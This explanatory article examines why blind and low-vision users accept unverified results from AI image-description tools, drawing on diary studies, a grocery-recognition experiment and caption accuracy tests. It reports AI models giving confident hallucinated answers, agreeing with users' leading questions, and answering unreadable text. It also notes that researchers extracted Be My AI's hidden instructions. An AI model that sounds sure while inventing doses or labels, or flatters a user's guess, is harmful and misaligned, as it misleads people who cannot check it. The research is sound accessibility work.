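# Why blind and low-vision people accept unverified AI recognition of images

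## What do these tools do, and when is trust in them too high?

Blind and low-vision people use AI on phones and camera glasses to read labels and packages, identify objects, describe scenes and answer questions about images. The user takes a photo or points the camera, and a voice reads out the result a few seconds later. People use them for jobs that once needed a sighted helper, such as sorting post or matching clothes. The tools also make mistakes, and someone who cannot see the object may have no quick way of noticing one.

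In the column *AI and Accessibility*, Morris (2020), then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that many disabled people have to rely on an AI system's output "without the ability to verify" it, giving the example of a blind person using computer vision. She added that blind participants in an earlier study by her group had trusted an image-captioning system too much, even when its captions made little sense. Being unable to check a result doesn't necessarily lead people to trust it, and people who can check a result may not bother. Experiments would have to test whether the inability to check causes the excess trust.

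### From the camera to the voice

Suppose a blind cook wants chickpeas for a curry. Her cupboard holds a dozen tins that all feel alike, so she picks one up and photographs it with her phone.

Errors can start with the photo. A label runs all the way round a tin, so the camera captures less than half of it, possibly only the recipe. The cook's thumb may cover a word. If she wears camera glasses instead, the lens sits to one side of her face. In *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*, Meta tells users to keep in mind that the camera is on the left. Google's help page for its recognition app, *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings*, lists poor lighting, blur, low resolution and obstruction among the things that can affect a description. A sighted person can see a bad photo on the screen and retake it, but the cook doesn't know that she needs to. Morris pointed out that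 the models of her day had learned from sighted people's photos, and that blind people's photos tend to be of far lower quality.

Next, a model turns the photo into words. An older recogniser scores each entry in a fixed list of labels, and the app announces the entry with the highest score. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text and answers in free language, builds a sentence piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation given the photo and the words so far. Neither process can check its output against the tin itself. Suppose the tin holds chicken soup, but the photo shows only the letters CHICK before the label curves out of view, and the multimodal model produces "a tin of chickpeas in water". Nothing in the photo supports "in water", and researchers call such content a hallucination.

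The answer usually reaches the cook through a screen reader, software that speaks what is on a screen or sends it to a braille display. Be My Eyes explains in *Using Be My AI* that its AI tool composes a reply word by word but withholds it until it is complete, so that the screen reader gets it all at once. Listening adds errors when an extractor fan drowns out a word, "fifteen" sounds like "fifty", or the one useful fact is in the middle of a long paragraph. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, reported on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave lengthy answers when blind users needed a specific piece of visual information.

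The cook hears "chickpeas" and opens the tin.

She would have heard the same sentence in the same voice if the tin had held chickpeas. The software may compute a probability for each piece of its answer, but it doesn't read those numbers aloud, and Morris described turning them into something a user can act on as an open challenge. An answer can also sound confident when it is wrong. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, a 2023 safety document for the model behind the first version of Be My AI, records a tester's complaint that it had "very confidently" listed a menu item that did not exist. A sighted diner could check that answer against the menu. Some apps guard against the worst photos. Be My AI, for example, asks for another picture when the first is out of focus or off centre, and the user can ask it whether a photo is blurred. These checks help, but they depend on the AI detecting the fault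 in the same bad photo.

A person's ability to catch the AI's errors depends partly on their remaining sight. "Blind and low-vision" (BLV) covers people who see nothing and people whose sight, even with correction, is too limited for the task. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study with 20 BLV people, some with no light perception and some with low vision. A person with low vision may recognize a tin of soup by its red label, or hold it close enough to make out the large letters. Apple's *Accessibility Features* page describes separate tools for these needs. VoiceOver is a screen reader that works in speech or braille, while Magnifier enlarges the camera's view and can show a description as high-contrast text, so the user gets the picture and description together. Meta's *AI glasses empower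 people who are blind or have low vision* quotes a blind filmmaker who uses the AI to check his own sight, asking his glasses to confirm that his camera settings are "what I think I see". An average for "BLV users" therefore combines people who differ in how well they can check the AI's answers.

### From captions to conversation

The tools of a few years ago gave much less detail, so there was less for them to get wrong. *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), an article from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), gives a typical automatic caption: "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass." AFB fairly calls this almost useless in practice, but it at least reads like a guess. Google also told users of the first version of Lookout, in *With Lookout, discover your surroundings with the help of AI*, that the app takes "a best guess" at what it detects.

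Multimodal models let users ask about what they want to know. Be My Eyes tested Be My AI with blind users in 2023, and at the end of that year Microsoft released Seeing AI on Android with generative features and richer descriptions (*Seeing AI App Launches on Android*). For the diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built an app that imitated these products and ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants made 551 diary entries over two weeks, and in 375 of them (68%) they followed the first description with a conversation. One man wanted to know how a sighted person would understand his clay sculptures, and asked about the parts one by one. Others asked about medicines, dosages, allergens and whether food was done.

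As the answers became more specific, so did the mistakes. The diary study found wrong addresses, cooking times and dosages, such as 100mg instead of 200mg. A caption like "bottle, table" doesn't give a dose, so it can't get one wrong. In a conversation, the user's expectations may also influence the answer. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If so, asking "These are the chickpeas, aren't they?" is riskier than asking "What is written on this tin?"

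### The main tools in late 2026, and their makers' warnings

Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people to sighted volunteers over video, and now also offers Be My AI, which describes photos automatically. The user sends a photo and hears a description, then can ask questions, add another photo, or turn to a volunteer if the answer seems doubtful. Be My Eyes tells people not to use Be My AI for medicines, dosages or other safety matters. In 2023, OpenAI reported that Be My Eyes also warned against relying on it to check ingredient lists for allergens or to cross a street.

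Microsoft's Seeing AI is a free app that reads text, identifies products and describes photos. Under EU rules it counts as a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, so it has a formal manual. The *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) warns that the app is "not always accurate", that nobody should use it where they could come to harm, and that it should not be anyone's "primary or exclusive technology" for learning about their surroundings. Microsoft also makes the user responsible for assessing the conditions of use and the risk. This is an odd thing to ask of blind and low-vision people, since the conditions that matter most (light, distance, what is in the frame) are largely visual.

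Lookout, one of Google's two products, has seven modes, including ones for text, banknotes, documents and food labels. The food mode can scan barcodes, which would have suited the cook because a partly visible barcode usually gives no result, while a partly visible word gives a plausible wrong one. In the image mode, users in the US, UK and Canada can ask follow-up questions in English. Google warns that the mode for exploring a room is less accurate than the others.

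The newer product, Gemini Live, is the spoken version of Google's general chatbot, Gemini. On October 1, 2026, Google added a feature called Guided Vision for blind and low-vision users. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the feature describes the camera's view as the user moves and, to address the framing problem, gives spoken instructions such as to pan right, tilt down or step back. Google developed it with Aira, a service that connects blind people to remote sighted assistants, and with more than 1,000 of Aira's testers. Keverenge relays the usual caution that it can make mistakes and that people should not rely on it for navigation or obstacle detection, or in place of a white cane. Sight Support West, a British charity, reports in *Apps that make a difference* that some people compare Gemini Live to "having a helpful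 friend".

Apple has built similar abilities into the iPhone. VoiceOver and Magnifier users can press a button, ask about what is in front of the camera and follow up in their own words. Apple (2026) announced this in May with a picture of someone asking how much an energy bill is for. Apple warns in a footnote against relying on either tool in high-risk situations, for navigation or for medical purposes.

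Smart glasses do the same work without the user having to hold a phone. Envision's assistant, Ally, reads print, scans documents and describes scenes on both phones and smart glasses. One model, the Ally Solos, launched at $399. Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses read text, describe surroundings, let the wearer hold a running conversation about the camera's view and can call a Be My Eyes volunteer. Other developers also build apps for Meta's glasses. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, describe ScribeMe, an app by a blind 20-year-old that gave his sister a running commentary on a safari through her Meta glasses. Meta promotes the glasses to blind customers with the words "Confidence in every step" on a page that has no warning about accuracy, though the company may well give one elsewhere.

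Most of these companies tell users not to use the tools with medicines or other hazards, but the diary participants asked about medicines anyway. A general warning doesn't help users pick out the one wrong answer among the right ones, and someone alone with two similar boxes of tablets may have no other way to tell them apart.

### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Trust is a person's belief that a result is right, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is acting on the result. A cook who says they don't trust the app but opens the tin it identified has still relied on it. Over-trust is trust or reliance greater than the tool's accuracy on that task warrants. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in results matches how often those results are right. Someone who feels 80% sure of each answer in a batch is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers are correct.

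A high trust rating doesn't prove over-trust. In the diary study, participants gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness, while it got 22.2% of their requests wrong and declined to answer another 10.8%. These figures can't be compared directly, because the rating isn't a percentage and nobody knows what rating a 22% error rate deserves. The app's opening descriptions were also much more accurate than its answers to follow-up questions, so the average rating may combine good experiences with the descriptions and bad experiences with the answers. And a participant who called the app trustworthy may still have checked what it said, for example by asking a neighbour about the tablets.

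Better evidence would be a record of each result, right or wrong, and of what the person did with it. There are four possible outcomes. Here they are for the cook, with the app answering "chickpeas" every time:

| | She accepts the answer | She rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right result:** the tin holds chickpeas | The curry goes ahead | She puts back the tin she wanted |
| **Wrong result:** the tin holds chicken soup | She opens the soup (a wrongly accepted result, or "false positive" in some papers) | She remembers that the chickpeas are on another shelf, and catches the error |

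Suppose two cooks each use an app to identify 100 tins, and it gets 80 right. One cook accepts every answer, including the 20 wrong ones, while the other accepts 76 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Both might rate the app four out of five. They treat right answers almost the same way, and differ mainly in how many wrong answers they accept, which is the bottom row of the table.

The cook who accepts everything may not be over-trusting the app, because she may correctly believe that it is right four times in five and decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Let *p* be the chance that a result is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one and *C* the effort of a reliable check. Accepting without a check makes sense when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *C*. If opening the wrong tin wastes ten minutes and reaching a volunteer takes three, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes,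 so it makes sense to skip the call. If she is cooking for a guest with a serious allergy, *L* is much larger, and the same habit with the same app becomes over-reliance. A sighted cook can check by glancing at the label, so checking is nearly always worthwhile.

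## How often do blind users accept a wrong result?

Blind and low-vision people accepted about half of the wrong results they heard in the only study that seems to have measured this. For *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) gave 12 people an app that identified groceries and asked them after every label whether it was right. Their answers fill in all four boxes of the cook's table.

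### The groceries and the app

The participants were 32 to 70 years old. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light and four were legally blind, which usually leaves some useful sight. The researchers sent each participant 15 products, an iPhone 8 with the app on it, a laptop for a Zoom call and a pair of camera glasses that let the researchers watch the session from the participant's point of view.

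An experimenter first went through the names of the 15 products. The participant then picked one up at random, photographed it and heard a label in synthesized speech. They told the experimenter whether they thought the label was right and how certain they were. After doing this for all 15 products, they went through the set again in a random order, so each person heard 30 labels.

Several products were easy to confuse by touch: Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, apricot and mango LaCroix (a canned sparkling water), two coffees, dill and oregano, and three bags of salty snacks.

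The app, URCam, was an older kind of recogniser with a fixed list of labels. Hong and Kacorri built it by further training InceptionV3, an image classifier from 2016, on 3,375 photos of the same products, 225 of each. Nine blind people had taken those photos for an earlier study, so the model was trained on the kind of picture it would be given.

For each photo, the model gives each of the 15 labels a score, and the scores add up to 1. The app returned "Don't know" if the top score was below 0.4 or if the entropy of the scores was above 2.0. Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread across the labels. For scores *p*₁ to *p*₁₅ it is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is zero when one label has the whole score and highest when all 15 scores are equal. After a "Don't know", the participant kept taking photos until the app produced a label.

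This rule works for a photo that could show almost anything, but much less well for one that could show either of two things. Suppose the model gives apricot 0.52 and mango 0.48. The top score is above 0.4 and the entropy is only about 0.7 (or 1.0 with logarithms to base 2), so the app announces apricot even though mango scored almost as high.

Participants heard "Don't know" from the app 216 times, in about eight of each person's 30 trials. More than half the time, they then turned the product to show another side. The app therefore withheld its least confident answers, but 24% of the labels it gave were still wrong.

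### How many wrong labels got through

Each person met 7.33 wrong labels on average. The number ranged from 4 to 13, according to Hong (2021), in *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users' Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition*, the doctoral dissertation in which the study first appeared. On average, participants identified 49% of the errors they met. The mean counts per person were:

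| | Accepted as right | Rejected as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| **Wrong label** | 3.67 | 3.17 |

People accepted 96% of the correct labels and 54% of the wrong ones, so they didn't accept every label. About four in five of the labels they rejected were wrong.

The "accepted" column is more useful to someone in a kitchen. On average, each person accepted 25.5 labels, of which 3.67, or about 14%, were wrong. If they had accepted every label, about 23% would have been wrong. Their judgement removed nearly half of the errors, and they rejected an average of less than one correct label each. Out of 100 tins, they would have accepted 12 wrong labels, compared with 20 and 5 for the two imaginary cooks.

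The four means add up to 29.5 labels instead of 30, and the wrong labels among them add up to 6.84 instead of 7.33. Across the 12 participants, about six labels are therefore missing from the published counts, all of them wrong. Hong and Kacorri mention seven trials in which participants couldn't tell whether the label was right, and they treated these as uncertain rejections. Some of the seven may be missing from the counts, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. Even if participants had accepted all six missing labels, 16% of accepted labels would have been wrong instead of 14%, so the gap makes little difference. The dissertation also gives a mean of 0.5 instead of 0.83 for right labels rejected, and it uses "false negative" for a missed error, which the later paper calls a "false positive".

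The small sample matters much more than these discrepancies. The share of errors that people caught had a standard deviation of 0.32, about what you would get if the 12 scores were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. By the usual calculation, the true average for people like these could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Each person's score is also based on only a handful of errors.

The 14% depends on the accuracy of this particular app as well. Let *p* be the chance that a label is right, *a* the share of right labels that people accept and *m* the share of wrong labels that they accept. Then the share of accepted labels that are wrong is

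(1 − *p*)*m* / [(1 − *p*)*m* + *pa*]

With *p* = 0.77, *a* = 0.96 and *m* = 0.54, this gives the 14% above. If the app were right 95% of the time and the same people stayed just as alert, the figure would fall to about 3%. People who rarely meet an error may stop listening for one, but even if they accepted every wrong label, only about 5% of the labels they accepted would be wrong. A more accurate tool would therefore help even careless users, at least until they began to use it for riskier jobs.

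### Certainty, speed and practice

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the labels they accepted were correct. The 12 participants were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a correct label and in 84% of the trials where they accepted a wrong one, or about 37 of 44. Advising them to ask someone when unsure would have prompted a second look at only about seven of those 44 wrong labels.

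People's certainty was a better guide to whether they were right when they rejected a label than when they accepted one. They felt sure in 76% of the trials where they rejected a wrong label and 40% of those where they rejected a correct one, though there were only about ten of the latter.

People took about four seconds on average to decide when they were very certain, and around eight when they were less certain. The correlation between certainty and time was weak (0.27), so in any single case a quick verdict is a poor sign that someone was certain.

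Going through the products a second time didn't help participants catch more errors. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took less time per verdict, 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, but were less certain, whether they were right or wrong. Hong and Kacorri attribute this uncertainty mainly to the app's giving different labels for similar products. One woman heard something different the second time and "became uncertain about trusting what it was telling me". She had reason to doubt the app, but she couldn't tell from the mismatch alone which label was wrong. Hong and Kacorri also describe no step in which participants were told how they had done in the first round, so they had little to learn from.

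Even so, eight of the 12 disagreed afterwards that errors had been difficult to identify, three of them strongly. Participants couldn't tell a missed error from a right answer, so they could only look back on the errors they had caught, some of which were easy. One man noticed that a supposed can of diced tomatoes moved about more like a liquid, as chicken broth does. A woman knew that one label had to be wrong because the app had called both of her LaCroix cans apricot. Three participants strongly agreed that the task was hard; two blamed the inconsistent labels, and the third had trouble remembering all the products on the list.

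### Why some people never verify

In the week before the task, Hong and Kacorri interviewed the same 12 people about the apps they used in daily life. Some used more than one, so the answers cover 20 person-app pairs, nine of which involve Seeing AI. People said they never verified the results in nine of the 20 pairs, and did so occasionally at most in another nine. Hong and Kacorri call the pairs with no verification the majority of cases, but they are just under half. A few pairs involve Aira or Be My Eyes, where a sighted person gave the answer at that time, so the figures are not only about AI.

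The most common reason for not verifying a result was that people believed the app (seven cases). A legally blind man who used Seeing AI said, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it." Another participant rarely verified Lookout's results because he found it "pretty accurate".

In six cases, people thought they would notice a mistake anyway. One woman had learned the patterns in her apps' misreadings and could work out what the numbers should have been. A man who used Seeing AI on his groceries knew it sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but he didn't "consider it wrong enough to call it wrong". Mistaking one soup for another would matter, though, to someone who can't eat one of them.

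Some of these people were probably checking results without calling it that. Participants described comparing the app's label with the texture, shape and weight of the object in their hand, which is a check independent of the app, so "never verified" may overstate how passively they accepted the results.

In 16 of the 20 pairings, participants agreed that they cared about misrecognitions, and they cared most about things like money and expiry dates. But in six pairings they said they had never come across a misrecognition. Hong and Kacorri point out that people may not have perceived every error, which seems plausible given the grocery task. One woman with low vision said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." Another said that sighted people had sometimes pointed out mistakes she hadn't noticed in what her scanning app read to her.

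### Everyday use and newer models

The grocery task may understate how often people accept errors in ordinary life. The experimenter watched participants and asked them to judge every label, but nobody prompts people to do this when they cook at home. Participants also knew the 15 possible answers beforehand, and each product came up once per round, so a repeated label revealed an error. People don't have these clues when they identify a gift from a stranger or products in an unfamiliar shop.

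Other features of the task push the estimate in the opposite direction. The set had an unusual number of items that were hard to tell apart, and *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of product captions, suggests that their similar shapes and sizes may explain why participants missed so many errors. Mistakes also had no consequences, so participants had no reason to phone a friend, as someone might with two boxes of tablets. For quick, low-stakes tasks, the prompting probably matters more than these features, so everyday acceptance is probably higher than the study found, though it could easily be lower for medicines.

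The age of the app is a harder problem. According to Hong's dissertation, the data were collected no later than 2021, before Be My AI existed. URCam also gave short labels, while current tools give a paragraph. Hong and Kacorri expected longer descriptions to make errors harder to detect. That is plausible, but longer descriptions also contain more details that can conflict with what the user already knows.

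Newer studies show that people catch some errors and accept others, but they don't provide a comparable rate. In *Say It My Way* (2026), 11 blind people used Be My AI in their daily lives and recorded 363 interactions. Users often noticed an error when it contradicted something they knew. One woman asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad, was told "February 2024", and knew the salad couldn't be that old. A few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as a microwave's control panel or a washing machine's knobs. These answers were hard to check, so the users trusted them. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were. Participants said most of their interactions had succeeded, but that doesn't show how often they accepted wrong answers, because a user who believes a wrong answer would also report a success.

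In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), 15 blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in single AI descriptions. They correctly flagged only seven incorrect claims in 45 trials. This is again a count of the errors they caught, not the rate at which they caught them.

*I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication. It is a study of 12 blind screen-reader users doing spreadsheet tasks with AI tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. According to a summary of the study, every participant checked the output and none fully trusted it, yet about half of the visual errors, such as missing charts and wrong colours, went unnoticed. There were only 15 visual errors, and spreadsheet work differs from identifying groceries in photos. Still, the result shows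 that people can accept a wrong result even after checking it. Hong and Kacorri's counts in the grocery study don't separate these cases from those where people never checked.

Users may also have become warier since 2021. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, describes BLV people as treating AI descriptions with "calibrated skepticism rather than full acceptance". One participant verified anything needed for work because "there could be a hallucination", and another knew the subject well enough to catch a wrong measurement. Interviews can't show whether the scepticism is in fact calibrated, because they don't test whether people doubt the descriptions that are wrong. Participants in the grocery study also thought they were good at spotting errors.

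Researchers still cite that study when they need a figure. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding on certainty to argue that a blind map reader has to take a spoken answer on trust. Nobody seems to have repeated the count with a current multimodal model. Doing so would mean changing the method as well as the app, because one answer from such a model can contain a dozen claims, and a listener may believe the brand, doubt the flavour and miss the dose.

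## How accurate are the tools, and how accurate do they seem?

When 20 BLV people used GPT-4o in their everyday lives from October to December 2024, its first description of a photo was nearly always right, but about one in five of its answers to follow-up questions contained something false. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, who ran this diary study, compared each description and answer with the photo itself, so they could count errors that the participants had never noticed.

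### Good descriptions, worse answers

The app first described each photo in a single sentence, which the researchers checked for hallucinations. They found none in 505 of the descriptions (91.8%) and more than one in only four. One of those four described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

Participants then asked 626 questions. The researchers set aside 77 that couldn't be answered from the photo and marked the responses to the other 549. The app answered 311 (56.6%) correctly and in full, and another 35 correctly but incompletely. It mixed true and false information in 43 cases and gave only false information in 79, which together make up the 22.2% error rate. The app declined to answer 59 questions, and the rest got an irrelevant reply or a connection failure.

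The error rate is higher when only the questions the app answered are counted. Of its 468 answers, 26% contained something false. The app did worst on questions about text and graphics, the most common kind, where 54 of 156 responses (34.6%) contained false information. Excluding refusals and failures, participants who asked these questions got false information in 54 of 118 answers, or 46%. The app did much better on questions about visual features such as colour, answering 77.1% correctly.

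Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that training explains the gap in accuracy between descriptions and answers. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer a plausible answer to "I am unsure". The researchers also cite evidence that models become less reliable as conversations grow longer, but that can't explain much here, because the average conversation had fewer than two questions. A simpler explanation is that the questions were harder. A one-sentence description could cover whatever was plainest in the photo, and users then asked about what it left out, such as the small print. If so, a good description is weak evidence that the next answer will be right.

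### Does a good description earn trust for the answers?

Suppose a blind cook photographs a box from her freezer and hears "a frozen lasagne". The box is the right size and weight, so she has good reason to believe the app. She asks how long to cook it, and the same voice says 25 minutes. She could easily treat the first answer as strong evidence that the second is right.

The diary study can't show whether trust carries over in this way. Participants rated their trust once per entry, after the whole exchange, and the paper doesn't compare ratings for entries with right answers to ratings for entries with wrong ones. The researchers have the data to make that comparison. But to show that the description caused the trust, they would need an experiment that varied the description and kept the answer the same.

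Participants rated 446 entries, calling 270 of them "trustworthy" or "extremely trustworthy" and giving only 26 one of the two lowest ratings. But 122 answers contained false information. Some of those answers came from the same conversation, and about a fifth of all entries had no completed survey. Even so, 26 low ratings are probably too few to cover every conversation that contained a false answer. Many of these conversations probably got the middle rating, "somewhat trustworthy", or better. The middle rating may express real doubt, so the ratings don't show how many people the app misled.

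Low ratings typically followed an error that the participant discovered straight away, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant gave a low rating after the app got the location of a car stereo button wrong.

Participants also gave low ratings more often when they wanted something read, which was the task with the most errors. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute these ratings to erratic reading and unpredictable refusals, as the app read some labels in full, summarised others and declined to read some letters. The low ratings may therefore not mean that participants could tell when the app was wrong. Users notice a refusal but can't tell by listening that a dose is wrong, so an app that declines to answer could lose more trust than one that invents answers.

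### Trust rises with accuracy

An earlier diary study from the same Cornell group shows that users don't trust every description. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) analysed 316 entries from 16 blind and low-vision people. The app in the study used a Microsoft captioning model from before Be My AI, and users couldn't ask it questions. The researchers scored each description from 1 to 3 by how well it matched what a sighted person would see. They gave 114 descriptions the lowest score, 101 the middle score and 101 the highest.

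Mean trust was 2.43 out of 4, against 3.76 out of 5 in the later study. To put the scales on a common footing, subtract 1 from each rating and divide by the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings:

- **Captioning model:** (2.43 − 1) / 3 = 48%
- **GPT-4o:** (3.76 − 1) / 4 = 69%

Both scales had "not at all" as their lowest option, so its use can be compared directly. Participants chose it for 32% of entries with the captioning model and 3% with GPT-4o. Over the same period, the accuracy of descriptions, rescaled in the same way, rose from 48% to roughly 95%.

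The comparison is rough because the participants were different people and the earlier scale was meant to measure their willingness to act on a description. The later accuracy score penalized only false details, so a vague sentence could count as fully accurate. The later trust ratings also covered the conversations, where accuracy was much lower. Still, the fall from 32% to 3% is hard to explain unless users noticed that the tool had improved.

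The earlier study provides better evidence because the same people used the same app throughout. They trusted the accurate descriptions more than the inaccurate ones, and the relationship was strong (*t* = 11.4, *p* < 0.001) after the researchers allowed for differences between participants and between their goals. This wouldn't happen if people trusted whatever they heard. Most participants already knew something about what they were photographing. For example, they might identify a shirt by touch and ask the app only for its colour.

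This knowledge sometimes let them get useful information from a bad description. A woman who photographed a church pew got a description of a wood cabinet with "a white device" on it. She worked out that the device was probably the paper notes for the sermon, and rated her trust at 3 out of 4. Her trust wasn't misplaced, because she had relied only on the parts that were right.

People trusted the app most, at 2.89 out of 4, when they were testing it or learning to use it, often by photographing things they already knew. The descriptions in these entries were about average in accuracy (1.99 out of 3, compared with 1.95 overall). These people were in a good position to check the descriptions, so the result counts against the idea that people trust the app simply because they can't check it. They may have rated it generously because nothing depended on the answer.

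Several participants said they had built their trust through tests like these. One woman took many of her photos in a neighbourhood where she had lived for six years, and could check the descriptions with her remaining sight or ask her spouse. Testing gives people real feedback, but only about the things they test. Another participant photographed a chapel because she wanted to go in alone. The description mentioned no people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. She was right, but she could not have learned how often the app leaves people out by photographing her own kitchen.

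### Errors that nobody notices

Outside such tests, an error lowers perceived accuracy only if the user notices it. With *p* again for the chance that a result is right, and *a* and *m* for the shares of right and wrong results that people accept, the share that seems wrong to the user is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) + *p*(1 − *a*)

The labels that users reject include both errors they catch and correct labels they mistake for errors. In the grocery experiment, participants rejected about 14% of the labels, while about 23% were wrong. The app was therefore right about 77% of the time but seemed right to participants about 86% of the time.

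More experience doesn't close this gap. After a thousand tins, the cook's estimate of the error rate will be very precise but still wrong. The gap can also grow when a tool changes. Suppose a new version makes just as many errors, but they are more plausible, so people accept 90% of them instead of 54%. The apparent error rate would fall from 14% to about 5%, and users would reasonably report that the app had got much better. This could explain some of the rise in trust between the two diary studies, though the descriptions had clearly improved as well.

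A survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in March 2025, part of *It's trained by non-disabled people*, fits this account. Respondents rated how often they met various errors in product captions, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Captions that left out critical information scored highest, at 3.82. Inaccurate captions scored 3.24, and made-up ones 2.66. Omissions may be more common, but they are also easier to notice. Someone who wants to know the flavour of a yogurt can tell when the caption doesn't give it, but may not notice when the caption gives an invented one.

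Some respondents discovered errors only much later. One called the pharmacy after a prescription seemed to be taking too long to finish. Another put on the wrong kind of lotion, and would have assumed the tool had identified it correctly if someone hadn't told them that the lotion had left a white cast on their skin.

### The photos blind people take

The same team then tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products that blind people had taken. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety without a serious mistake. The researchers marked all 7,436 captions by hand, because the usual automatic scores reward similar wording and could pass "Coke Zero" for "Diet Coke". The two strongest models did as follows:

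| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| Any fault or combination | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% |

Two models that anyone can download, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, were about 86% accurate on good photos, but on faulty ones Llama's accuracy fell to 44% and Molmo's to 36%.

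The researchers chose how many good and bad photos to include, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. Faulty photos are common, though. In the 2024 diary study, 92% of photos were sharp, but 64% had poor lighting and only about half showed the whole subject. The product test also counted captions as failures when they only left out the flavour. The researchers had instructed the models to avoid vague language, which may have led to more guessing.

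Some of the wrong answers were detailed. Given a blurred photo of a can of kidney beans, Gemini described a can of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, including the picture of strawberries on the label. When a photo cut off most of the brand name on a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper and the other three models called it Pepsi. Small differences between photos could change the result. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was missing. Three of the four got it right in a second photo that showed the whole letter, but a blind person would have had no way of knowing which photo they had taken.

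Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92 photos from blind people, without giving it the question each person had asked about the photo. They counted a description as accurate mainly if it answered that question. By this measure, 63.0% of the descriptions were accurate, or 76.1% when the model was also given questions that earlier users had asked about similar photos. Many of the failures were therefore true descriptions that didn't answer the person's question. Others were factual errors, such as reading a temperature setting of 75 degrees as 73 in one description and 77 in the other.

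Nobody seems to have repeated the product test with the leading models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. Video is still difficult. *VIABench*, a July 2026 benchmark built on videos from blind people, found that current models struggled, especially when they had to warn the user of something in time.

### Blaming the photo

Users who notice an error may not blame the AI for it. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six BLV people, who often blamed their own camera work. One said, "It's garbage in, garbage out," and listed bad lighting and standing too close or too far away. If the cook catches ten errors and blames her photography for five, she will count only five against the app, and it will seem even more accurate than the formula above implies.

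She would be partly right, since faulty photos do lead to more errors. But the product test included only photos in which sighted researchers could identify the product, and GPT-4.1 still failed on a quarter of the faulty ones. The faults made the task harder, but the model could have asked for another photo instead of giving a wrong caption.

Six interviews can't show how common this habit is. The person who said "garbage in, garbage out" was describing an app that gave no answer ("can't tell me what it is"). People may blame themselves when the app can't identify something, but blame the app when it makes something up. Another of the six said hallucinations made them "really hesitant".

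In the product survey, some people blamed the developers instead. One complained that it wasn't enough for an app to call a photo bad, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough. So people who blame their photography often don't know what they did wrong and can't easily do better next time.

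### Declining to answer

An app that warned users when a photo was bad would spare them much of this guesswork. Sometimes a warning is the only right response, because no model can read a dose that the photo doesn't show. *It's trained by non-disabled people* cites a study in which only 46% of the 265 photos blind people took of medicine packages were legible.

In 2025, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles got Be My AI to reveal its hidden instructions, one of which was to suggest calling a volunteer whenever it was unsure of an answer. This helps only if the model can detect when its answer may be wrong.

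In the 2024 diary entries, GPT-4o declined mostly when it treated something as private, and it did so inconsistently. It read out one participant's letter about his salary but refused to read the details on another participant's mail. When text was unreadable, it still gave confident-sounding answers. Users could therefore learn very little from its refusals about whether to believe its other answers.

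In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, then tested 13 freely available models on the kinds of task the respondents had mentioned. On photos and questions from blind people, the models scored between 40% and 76%, and the two best had been trained on material from the same collection as those photos and questions. When the researchers translated the questions into 34 languages, no model averaged more than 45%.

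They also asked about things that a video didn't show. One question was "What does this parcel say?" The right response was that the video didn't contain enough information, but a model answered "Amazon".

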